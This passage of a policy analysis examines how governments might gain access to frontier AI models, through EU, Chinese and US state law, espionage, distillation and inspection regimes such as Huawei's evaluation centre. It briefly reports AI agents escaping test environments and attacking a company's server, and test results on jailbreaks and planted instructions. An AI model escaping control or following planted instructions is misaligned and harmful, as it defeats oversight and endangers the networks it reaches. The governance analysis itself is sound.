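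Pistillo finds this the more persuasive argument that the Act covers internal models, though he considers the question open. However, a recital helps judges interpret a law but cannot create a duty by itself. The Act also defines putting a system into service as supplying it for use in the Union, so the argument is much stronger for a model that engineers use in Paris than for one used only in San Francisco. Pistillo suggests that the Act might still apply to a foreign system if the company's European staff use its output, but that rule concerns AI systems, while Article 92 gives access to models.

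Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) discusses whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment, a related problem raised by the summer's break-ins. The Act exempts testing before release unless it takes place in real-world conditions. An agent that attacks a European company's server is acting in the real world, but an escape hardly fits the Act's definition of real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose. The Commission has still been able to ask about the incidents because both companies already sell other models in the EU.

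### One refusal under each law

Suppose a large developer in San Francisco has finished a model that only its American staff use. The developer sells older models in Europe but nothing in China, and plans to release the new one in two months. Regulators ask to test the new model now, and the developer declines.

| Authority | Before anyone outside the company has the model | After a release in the authority's territory |
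|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Talks; formal questions about models already sold in the EU; a disputed claim to access | Access, up to the weights if the test needs them; fines; restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | No power | No lawful launch without an assessment and filing; inspections; blocking of foreign services |
| California | Summaries of risk from internal use; a lawsuit if the developer fails to send them | The public report and incident reports; the same penalties |
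| New York, from January 2027 | Summaries of risk, if the law applies to the model | The public report and incident reports; higher penalties for repeat violations |

CAISI and UK AISI could ask for access again. A US federal order to hand over the model would have the same doubtful statutory basis as an order for any other unreleased model.

The AI Office has more options than the table shows, because it should already know that the model exists. A provider must notify the Commission when it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models. The office could then ask the provider about internal tests and safeguards in informal talks. The provider could decline to answer, and it would have a good argument that Article 92 doesn't yet apply.

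If the developer went ahead with its European launch, the Commission could try to stop it. Its procedural rules allow urgent interim measures, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The Commission would need signs of an infringement and a risk of serious damage. Failing to notify the Commission of the model would be an infringement, but declining an informal request to test it is not. The developer might argue that the Commission has given itself a power that Parliament didn't grant, since Articles 93 and 101 don't mention interim measures. No court has considered the point.

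After the launch, the Commission could issue a formal decision demanding access by a fixed date. If the developer still refused, the Commission would send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a response before imposing a fine. The EU's power to compel access is therefore most secure after release, when testing can no longer prevent the first harm. The voluntary American framework gives officials access to a model earlier, but only if the developer agrees.

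The developer could also withhold the model from the EU. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's territorial rule, which covers any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Even a small preview would probably count if one participant were a European bank, because the Act covers supply in the course of business whether or not the customer pays. But if no one in the EU gets the model, the Commission has little basis for demanding it, even though an attacker elsewhere could use it against European networks. The CAC likewise has little basis for demanding a model that no one in China gets, and can only have a foreign service blocked if it reaches Chinese users without approval.

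The Commission met a mild version of this refusal in spring 2026, before its powers began. Anthropic was offering Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, but the AI Office's talks with the company had not secured access. Regnier promised that from August "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access", as quoted by LaCasse in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. OpenAI offered the Commission its new cybersecurity model before August.

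It is unclear whether OpenAI was offering its model for evaluation. Its representative, George Osborne, said the company aimed to ensure that European institutions and utilities were "properly defended", which means using the model rather than testing its safeguards. The possible recipients included the EU's cybersecurity agency as well as the AI Office, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. A formal decision under Article 92 would have to state the purpose and technical means of access, so the Commission would have to make that distinction clear.

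## Covert access: the public record, the law and what it could prove

If a developer refuses to cooperate and no law entitles a government to access the model, the government can examine it only covertly. No public case shows a government stealing a proprietary AI model to evaluate it. The closest cases involve the theft of designs for AI supercomputers and the mass collection of models' answers, and nobody has proved that a government directed either.

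### What counts as espionage

Espionage against an AI developer is the secret collection, by or for a government, of information that the developer has withheld. Broadly, a government can use someone inside the company, break into computers, intercept communications, or use the company's service under a false identity. An insider may bring out only documents, and someone posing as a customer gets only the answers that real customers get. The government needs a copy of the weights to run the model privately.

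The United States openly tests foreign models whose weights are public, which is not espionage. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it had downloaded and run on its own servers. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models in the study. Agents built on that model were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their working material. CAISI belongs to a department that promotes American AI, so it had an interest in the comparison. But anyone can download the same weights and repeat the tests, which is rarely possible with a spy agency's findings.

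A company that uses a rival's public service in violation of the service's terms breaches its contract and perhaps commits a crime. It commits espionage only if it is working for a government, and the same is true of an employee who takes files to start a business abroad. Proving that link is difficult, as American prosecutors found in the case of Linwei Ding.

### The Ding case

Ding, a Chinese national working as a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and then began founding his own. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In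 late 2023 he applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, writing that he planned to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure.

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. The Justice Department called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI. On August 20 the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges* reports that Chhabria had called the government's theory of intent a "real stretch" at an earlier hearing. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his finding that the evidence showed at most "an intent to make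 money off the Chinese government". No evidence at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that he meant to give it the secrets.

Ding's theft convictions stood. He was sentenced to a year minus one day in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Each theft count had carried up to ten years (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

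The secrets described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The Justice Department's description does not mention any model weights. A government that received these files would have learned a lot about how Google trains its models, but it could not have tested a model from them. It is unclear whether anyone received them. Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding "never used them, he never transferred them", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*.

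The case is therefore strong evidence that one employee could take valuable AI secrets from a leading company, but it does little to show that a state was spying. In addition to the criminal sentence, the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities in October under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, including Ding's company and a start-up investor called MiraclePlus. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) explains that this law covers foreigners who engage in or benefit from significant theft of trade secrets, so officials did not need the proof of a government connection that had been missing in court.

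### Accusations of distillation

Distillation, training one model on another's answers, has led to many more accusations than the theft of files has. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had worked around its access restrictions, and Google reported similar attempts on Gemini.

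The White House adopted the accusation in an April memorandum, which Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes. On September 8 the NSA, the FBI and CISA went further in a joint advisory by naming six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) and listing the American models each had targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models, and said DeepSeek's famous $5.6 million training cost left out the cost of data it had obtained through distillation.

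Several American companies and three agencies have reported the same pattern, so it is hard to believe that nothing happened. There is also independent evidence. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found researchers openly describing the practice (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). In one 2024 paper, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 selected answers from OpenAI's o1 model into 10,750 bilingual examples for training an Alibaba model. Such papers confirm that Chinese researchers train models on answers from American models, but not how many fraudulent accounts there were or who ran them. For that, outsiders mostly depend on the companies' own logs.

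The evidence that the Chinese government was involved is weaker. The advisory says the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", but does not say that officials ordered them. Reuters found government documents that encourage distillation as a way to spread AI through manufacturing, but none that instruct companies to distil American models. China's National Intelligence Law obliges companies to assist intelligence work, so officials could ask for what a company had collected, but the law does not show that they did.

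China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson describes distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. The companies named in the advisory did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, according to its article *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The ministry is right that the technique is common. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) recounts Elon Musk's testimony, in a lawsuit against OpenAI, that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent. But the ministry's reply does not address the accusation that the Chinese companies gained access through fraudulent accounts.

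People also disagree about how much the practice has helped Chinese developers. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason they have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the developers' work said it was one of several factors, along with better engineering and data. The open-model researcher Nathan Lambert, responding to Anthropic in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, prefers to call the practice training on synthetic data. Sokhansanj points out that DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges in Anthropic's figures, yet makes some of China's strongest models. That counts against a simple link between the number of exchanges and model quality, though DeepSeek may also have collected answers from other companies.

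Sokhansanj argues that distillation should not be called model theft, because the distiller never sees the weights or the code. That lack of access greatly limits evaluation. Someone with 13 million of Claude's answers knows how it responded to the requests behind them with its safeguards on, but cannot switch the safeguards off or look inside the model. According to the accusations, the companies wanted to build competing products, not to find out whether Claude was dangerous.

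### How well companies protect their weights

A government may have taken a model even though no case is public, because a successful spy would not disclose the theft and the victim may not know of it. A better way to judge is to compare the defences of AI companies with the resources of intelligence agencies. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), published by the American research organisation RAND, makes this comparison. It defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a company could probably stop.

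| Level | Attacker the company could probably stop | Rough size of such an operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person for days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | One person for weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people for months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | A hundred people for a year, up to $10 million |
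| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people for years, up to $1 billion |

Each level applies to a whole organisation, so a company with excellent encryption but careless hiring is not at SL4. RAND considered SL5 out of reach when it wrote the report, and expected companies to need government help to achieve it.

Leading companies' own statements suggest that in 2025 they were aiming for about the middle of this scale. When Anthropic introduced stricter security in May of that year, it said it was defending against organised criminals, corporate spies and most insiders. It explicitly excluded state programmes that targeted the company with novel methods or recruited its staff. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends RAND levels for models with particular dangerous abilities, but recommending a level does not show that the company meets it. Companies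 have presumably improved their security since, but no frontier developer is publicly known to have had outsiders confirm that it meets SL4 or SL5. It would be unwise to assume that a determined major power could not get in.

### What American law forbids and permits

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created both crimes in Ding's case. Section 1831 of title 18 covers anyone who steals a trade secret knowing or intending that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agents. Section 1832 covers theft for the economic benefit of anyone other than the owner. Prosecutors read "benefit" in section 1831 broadly enough to include a strategic advantage. On that reading, foreign agents who stole an American model for their government only to measure its hacking skills would still be committing economic espionage. A private researcher who did the same and published the results might not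 violate section 1832, because nobody would have gained economically, but could still face charges for breaking into the company's computers.

Those charges would come under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which punishes access to a computer without authorisation. The Act applies less clearly to someone who uses a public service under a false name. After the Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), breaking a website's terms is generally not a crime under the Act. Sokhansanj thinks evading a ban with false accounts might be, because the person is getting around a barrier to entry rather than just misusing access they were allowed to have.

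Both statutes exempt lawful spying by the US government. The Economic Espionage Act does not prohibit "otherwise lawful activity" by a US governmental body. Section 1030(f) of the computer crime statute exempts any "lawfully authorized" investigative, protective or intelligence activity of American law enforcement and intelligence agencies. An agency's power to spy must come from its own legislation and the president's orders. The exemptions only keep officers using that power from committing a crime under these two Acts. They do not apply to the law of the country where the model is, so an officer caught there could go to prison.

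Executive Order 14086, which President Biden signed in 2022, allowed American agencies to intercept foreign companies' trade secrets only to protect the national security of the United States or its partners, and not to give American companies a commercial advantage. Testing whether a foreign model can attack power grids would fit the permitted purpose, but passing the model's training methods to an American competitor would not.

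Spying on an American developer is much harder to justify legally. Executive Order 12333, the main order on intelligence work, treats a company incorporated in the United States as a "US person" unless a foreign government directs and controls it. Agencies may not collect foreign intelligence inside the country to learn about the domestic activities of US persons. To intercept a US company's communications under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, officials generally need a court order and must show probable cause that the company is a foreign power or an agent of one, which OpenAI and Anthropic are not. The FBI could get an ordinary search warrant if it had probable cause of a crime, but that would be compelled access approved by a judge, and the company would usually find out.

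### Espionage between states

No treaty generally prohibits peacetime espionage, although almost every country punishes it at home. For decades, some international lawyers have argued that it is lawful because so many states do it, while others have argued that those states are all breaking the law. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an expert group's study of how international law applies to cyber operations, concludes that cyber espionage does not in itself violate international law, but that the method used might, for instance if it damaged computers in the target country.

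Governments disagree about whether intrusions that cause no damage break international law. France holds that unauthorised entry into its systems can violate its sovereignty, while Britain doubts that sovereignty is a separate rule for cyber operations. A British agency that secretly copied a model from a French server could therefore believe it had broken no international rule, while the French government believed it had. No international court has settled the question.

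In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi announced that neither the United States nor China would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by computer "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". This was a political commitment, not a treaty. In 2018 the United States accused China of breaking it, which China denied.

A government that copied a foreign model purely to test it would not breach the 2015 commitment, because it would have no commercial intent. But weights are unusual among stolen secrets because the same file can be used for both testing and commercial purposes. An agency that has a model for testing could also give its own companies a working copy, and the victim can't see whether it has. If caught, even a government that had only tested the model would have trouble persuading anyone of that.

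### The argument for covert evaluation

The case for spying on a rival's model in order to evaluate it has three premises: the model may be dangerous, the rival will not disclose the danger, and secret access would reveal it. A government that accepts all three still has to show that it could use the knowledge, and that the knowledge would be worth the consequences of being caught.

A rival's model may be dangerous. In UK AISI's tests, Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a whole corporate network, and there is no reason why only American companies should be able to build such a model. But a government may already know roughly what the rival's model can do. Just Security puts the average gap between Chinese and American frontier models since 2023 at about seven months. If that still holds, American officials can estimate what a secret Chinese model can do by testing American models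 from the previous year, with the developers' help. This estimate would miss a Chinese model built for a special purpose, such as military hacking, or one that had suddenly closed the gap, so covert access has most to offer in those cases.

Rivals often disclose information about their models. Chinese companies have published the weights of many of their best models, and CAISI tested DeepSeek's without espionage. Foreign governments can read what American developers and UK AISI publish about American models. Governments can also ask each other for information. American and Chinese officials discussed distillation in Chengdu in July 2026, and according to Xinhua the two countries' leaders have agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. Such talks may produce little, but a government can't know that a rival will refuse until it asks. Rivals are most likely to withhold information about models that a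 company or an army keeps to itself, where publication is unlikely and officials have reason to hide a military advantage.

Whether secret access would reveal the danger depends on what the spies bring back. Stolen documents have the same weakness as documents a developer discloses, since someone else chose and ran the tests. A complete set of weights is much better because the government can run its own tests, though the copy would lack the developer's outer filters. This hardly matters if officials fear an attack by the rival government, which can have its own copy without filters. It matters more if they fear that criminals will misuse the rival's public service, because officials would then need to test the filters too.

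But a stolen copy may come without the tools and software that the model needs for long tasks. The spy agency would then have to build replacements without help from the developer's engineers, and guess whether they are as good as the originals. If the stolen model fails to break into a practice network, it may be because it lacks the original software.

Finding no dangerous ability is less reassuring when officials can test only an incomplete copy of a model. Suppose they think there is a 30 percent chance that a rival's model has some dangerous ability, and that their tests never find an ability that isn't there. If the tests would detect a real ability nine times in ten with the developer's cooperation, finding nothing would lower the probability to about 4 percent. If tests on an incomplete copy would detect it only half the time, finding nothing would lower the probability to only about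 18 percent.

A copy also becomes outdated. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 and had produced two successors, 5.1 and 5.2, by mid-November. A secret five-month study of Mythos 5 would have ended with findings about a model two versions old. Those findings could still be useful as a lower limit on the newer models' capabilities, because a company's later models are usually at least as capable, but they would be little help in assessing a new model's safeguards. The agency also has to consider that the rival may have discovered the intrusion and let it take a weaker model. If a developer cooperated, its records would offer some check against such a substitution.

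### Using the findings, and being found out

Covert access is useful to a government that can act quietly on what it learns. If officials use a stolen model to find an unknown flaw in the software that runs water plants, they can report it to the software's maker without saying how they found it. They can also shift money into cyber defence, or warn hospitals in general terms to expect more effective cyberattacks.

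Covert findings are much less useful for changing the rival's behaviour. To persuade a foreign developer to delay a release, officials would have to describe what its model did, which would reveal that they had it. If they withheld the details, the rival could dismiss the warning. American agencies had this difficulty in the distillation dispute, although they were accusers rather than spies. They published detailed conclusions but not all the underlying records, and China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless. Secret findings are also hard to correct. Other laboratories can criticise CAISI's DeepSeek results, but a mistake in a classified study may go uncorrected until someone acts on it.

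The distillation dispute also suggests what could follow if covert access were discovered. Just Security proposes restricting exports to the accused companies, then sanctioning individuals, and finally sanctioning the companies as a whole. It warns that China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals, for which the United States has few substitutes, and China's commerce ministry has promised "resolute countermeasures". In November The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot expected the gap between its major models to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. Distillation is only one cause of that threat, since Washington was restricting chips long before it complained about distillation. All this followed accusations against companies, and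 proof that an intelligence service had stolen a frontier model would probably bring a stronger response.

Rivals expect to be spied on, so discovering it does not always end their cooperation. The Chengdu talks, for example, took place after months of American accusations. A government that spied on a friendly developer might lose more, because the developer would have been cooperating more closely. In 2013 the *Washington Post* reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had collected data from the links between Google's and Yahoo's data centres overseas. Both companies encrypted those links, and American technology companies became warier of the government. If British intelligence were caught copying a model from a developer that works with UK AISI, the institute could lose access to every developer's models, and with it the ability to run better tests than the copy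 would allow.

Covert evaluation is therefore easiest to defend when a hostile government is hiding a model, no agreement is likely, and officials could act on a bad result without revealing it. It is a poor way to show that a model is safe, and it makes little sense against an ally.

### What satellites could and could not see

The United States and the Soviet Union came to accept being watched by each other as part of arms control. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and a summit in Paris collapsed soon afterwards. In 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and an interim agreement on offensive missiles, known as SALT I. Under both, each side would check the other's compliance by "national technical means", a deliberately vague phrase for satellites, radars and other remote sensors. Each side promised not to interfere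 with the other's sensors or use deliberate concealment that would impede them. The United States did not officially admit that it had spy satellites until 1978.

Satellites had advantages over the U-2 that explain much of this change. They took nothing and did not enter anyone's airspace. Both sides had them, so both gained from the rule. Each side could also use them to count the things that the agreements limited, such as missile silos and large radars, and could raise what it saw in a standing joint commission. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet Union denied the violation for years, admitted it in 1989 and then dismantled the radar.

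Remote sensors could do part of this work for AI. A large data centre is easy to spot by its heavy power lines and cooling equipment, so satellites can show roughly how much computing power a country is adding. If two governments agreed to limit that power, they could partly check each other without entering a building. But satellite images can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers, or whether a model is capable of attacking a water plant. Satellites could count missile silos, but a government that wanted to learn a model's abilities from outside would have to break into the company's computers, which is more like sending the U-2. Under later arms treaties, inspectors also went on site to check what satellites could not see.

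The treaties' rule against concealment would also be awkward to apply to AI. The Soviet Union could leave its silos uncovered without revealing how its missiles worked, but a developer that left its network open enough for a rival to check its models would also expose those models to theft.

### Spying as part of deterrence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, would give espionage a permanent role in keeping the peace. It argues that a major power would sabotage a rival's project, by cyberattack or, in the extreme, by attacking data centres, before the rival could build an AI that might give it lasting dominance. Each power knows this about the others, so none should dare to race ahead. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction,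 or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. It argues that MAIM already describes the world fairly well, and proposes to stabilise the situation by making clear what would provoke an attack and by giving rivals more insight into each other's projects.

Here, a government spies to learn whether a rival's project is approaching the point at which it must be stopped, not whether a model passes a safety test before release. It may not need a copy of the model to find out. But the judgement is at least as hard as in a safety test, because nobody has defined that point, and a mistake could lead to an attack on a harmless project.

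Barnett and Scher (2025) doubt that such a situation would stay stable in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It requires governments to see well into each other's projects and to be able to stop them. They write that both are probably possible while training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change. They rate the risk of war in such a world as high, though they expect slower AI development and a low risk of misuse. They would prefer countries to build the means for an agreed halt to dangerous AI development, and they ask how a world of threatened sabotage might turn into one with verified agreements.

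They also point out that the threat of sabotage works only if companies protect their models well enough to keep out terrorists and criminals, but not so well that rival states can't spy on them. In RAND's terms, developers would have to reach about SL3 and stay there. A company at SL5 would block the spying that deterrence relies on, while one at SL3 would leave its weights within reach of every capable state, including states that want to use the model rather than just monitor it. It is hard to imagine the United States asking its developers to stay at SL3 for the sake of stability, or believing that China had asked the same of its own.

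RAND's Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence in 2025. Nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack, which is usually unmistakable. Under MAIM, they would attack first, based on an intelligence estimate about a project that may be years from completion. The threat might still make a government more cautious. Defenders of MAIM can fairly reply that states will consider sabotage with or without the theory, but that doesn't show that their behaviour would be stable.

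Spying could upset this balance. Ben Buchanan, a scholar of cyber conflict, argued in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) that a state that finds an intruder in an important network often cannot tell whether the intruder came to watch or to prepare an attack, because both begin with the same access. A team that enters a developer's computers to evaluate a model could later delete the model or spoil its training. Under MAIM, the developer's government would have strong reason to assume sabotage, and might respond to an attempted safety test as if it were the start of an attack.

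## How other industries let governments inspect proprietary products

Governments openly inspect many other products whose makers keep the details secret. Brundage and colleagues note that companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and hired security testers on controlled terms. Officials have had similar access to telephone equipment, banks, chemical plants and airliners, with mixed results.

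### Huawei's source code in Britain

Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, became a major supplier to BT, Britain's largest phone company, in the mid-2000s. In 2008 the Security Service warned that the Chinese state might exploit weaknesses in the equipment to get into BT's network. Ministers had legal powers to intervene, but government lawyers expected that using them would lead to a court challenge and compensation costs, according to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Foreign Investment in the Critical National Infrastructure*, a 2013 parliamentary report. In 2010 the government made a written agreement with Huawei instead.

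Under that agreement, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. The centre's staff searched Huawei's source code for weaknesses. They also recreated parts of British phone networks and attacked the replicas. Huawei paid for the centre and employed the staff, who needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers. When the centre moved in 2018, British security teams and Huawei's headquarters each had to approve the new building, which would hold the company's code.

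No law required Huawei to show its code, and phone companies could choose whether to use the centre. Three of the five that bought from Huawei used it. Huawei had a commercial reason to cooperate, since a good reputation in Britain would help it win customers elsewhere. Even so, it did not begin releasing all the code the centre needed until March 2012.

The committee called this arrangement self-policing and wanted GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, to employ the staff. The national security adviser disagreed in the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), arguing that Huawei's non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers would complicate access for anyone outside the company. He recommended an oversight board chaired by a senior GCHQ official, with a Huawei executive as deputy, and gave GCHQ the lead in choosing the centre's senior staff.

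The HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report 2015* found that existing measures sufficiently reduced the risks from Huawei's equipment. The board's *Annual Report 2016* agreed, but rated the quality of Huawei's code below good industry practice. The 2017 report reached the same overall conclusion, but by then the centre was struggling to confirm that the code it inspected was the code that British networks ran.

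Phone equipment runs a binary, a file of machine instructions that engineers produce from source code. To confirm that it had inspected the real product's code, the centre had to build a binary from that code and compare it with the one in use. Huawei's headquarters had been sending only part of the code. Its engineers also could not reliably build the same binary twice, because build machines contained leftovers from earlier jobs and some tools gave different results each time.

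In its *Annual Report 2018*, the board cut its assurance to "limited". Huawei had sent all its code again, but engineers could rebuild only one product reliably. A year later, no British operator had been able to install that version. The *Annual Report 2019* found no material progress and described "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering. The *Annual Report 2020* said the centre had confirmed a match for eight product builds, but only as a special project. The centre also had to analyse five versions of one 5G base station for four operators. The *Annual Report 2021* again reported eight matching builds and praised fixes to individual flaws, but found no overall improvement in quality.

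As far as these reports show, the board gave its favourable conclusions in 2015, 2016 and 2017 before the centre had matched inspected code to any product in use. The centre was nevertheless good at finding flaws. In 2018, with 38 staff, it completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that led this work, did not think Chinese state interference had caused the defects. The inspectors had been looking partly for sabotage and had found bad engineering that any attacker could exploit.

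The centre normally reported a flaw to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time, but when it found a flaw of national significance in 2019, it withheld the full details from Huawei until the operators had had time to protect their networks. That year the NCSC required Huawei to rewrite some particularly poor code. Huawei's first repair introduced another major problem, but the company had fixed the original vulnerabilities by the end of 2020.

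The government eventually banned Huawei from 5G networks, but mainly because of American sanctions. In 2020 these cut Huawei off from American chip technology, so it had to redesign its products. The redesign made ten years of studying Huawei's earlier products less useful, and the NCSC advised that it could no longer manage the security of its products. The UK Government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022) announced orders to 35 operators to remove Huawei equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027. The orders were legally binding under section 105Z1 of the Communications Act 2003, whereas the board could only advise.

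### Examiners inside American banks

Bank examiners in the United States have broader access than the Huawei centre's staff had, and the law guarantees it. They may examine all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Federal law requires a full on-site examination of every large bank at least once a year, and some examiners work on site all year at the largest banks. Examiners read loan files, board minutes, internal audits and the bank's own risk models. Banks accept this in return for a charter and federal deposit insurance, much as firms in closely regulated industries accept inspections without a warrant.

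Most of what bank examiners learn and write is "confidential supervisory information", which belongs to the agency, so a bank generally may not publish even its own rating without permission. The Freedom of Information Act exempts examination reports. A separate statute lets a bank show examiners its lawyers' advice without losing the right to withhold that advice from an opponent in court. An AI developer would want the same protection before giving testers a legal memo about an incident.

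Examiners who find a problem first tell the bank in writing to fix it. If the bank does too little, they can lower its rating, agree on a private plan with it, issue a public order, impose fines or remove its managers. They have wide discretion over when to escalate, and at Silicon Valley Bank they escalated too slowly.

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On March 8, 2023, it announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on March 10.

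Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, published a review of the Fed's supervision of the bank that April. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. In late 2021 examiners had issued six findings about its ability to raise cash in an emergency. In several examinations they had also noticed weaknesses in how it managed interest-rate risk, but they were still planning a formal finding when it collapsed. In 2022 they began drafting an enforcement agreement but never finished it.

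Barr concluded that supervisors had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank was, and had not made it fix known problems fast enough. More access would probably not have helped, because the examiners already had the bank's records. Some staff told the review they had felt pressure to gather more evidence before acting. AI testers could reduce this pressure by agreeing deadlines in advance. For instance, they could be free to warn network operators if a developer had not answered a serious finding within ten days.

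Secrecy made the delay harder to notice, because depositors and investors didn't know about the 31 findings until the bank had failed. Publishing them earlier might have started the run sooner, just as publishing an unfixed flaw in a model would help attackers. Regulators can partly solve this problem by publishing totals. The Federal Reserve has reported how many findings are outstanding across groups of banks, so outsiders can see a backlog without learning which banks are weak. CAISI could do the same for AI developers, but there are so few that people might guess which one was late.

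### Managed access to chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons in almost every country. Member countries must declare plants that handle certain chemicals, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague visit a selection of them every year. The inspectors look for banned activity at plants that may use trade-secret methods to make medicines or pesticides.

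A member can also request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, declared or not, and under the treaty the other country may not refuse. The treaty sets out a timetable:

1. The requesting country names the site and the suspected violation. The OPCW's executive council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which takes a three-quarters majority. The host country gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands.
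2. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival in the country, the host must start recording the vehicles that leave the site.
3. The team and the host negotiate the boundary of the inspection and what the team will see. The host must let the team inside within 108 hours of its arrival.
4. The team may spend up to 84 hours inside, or longer if the host agrees.

Once inspectors are inside, managed access lets the host remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and have inspectors choose a random sample of buildings to enter. The host may also limit chemical analysis to checking for the chemicals listed in the treaty. Inspectors' instruments can check a sample against a library of those chemicals without revealing what else the sample contains.

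A host that conceals something must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion another way. For example, a company that covers a control panel because the settings would reveal how it makes a drug could let the inspectors sample the pipe below. If their instrument finds no listed chemical or breakdown product, they have evidence against the suspicion, and the settings stay secret.

No country is known to have requested a challenge inspection. Governments may fear that the team will find nothing, that the accused country will retaliate, or that the request will expose an intelligence source. The evidence about managed access therefore comes from practice exercises and thousands of routine inspections. No major theft of company secrets through these inspections has become public, but the companies expected the inspectors and usually had nothing to hide. Hosts may also be less cooperative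 when they have more at stake. The American law that implements the treaty lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids sending samples abroad for analysis.

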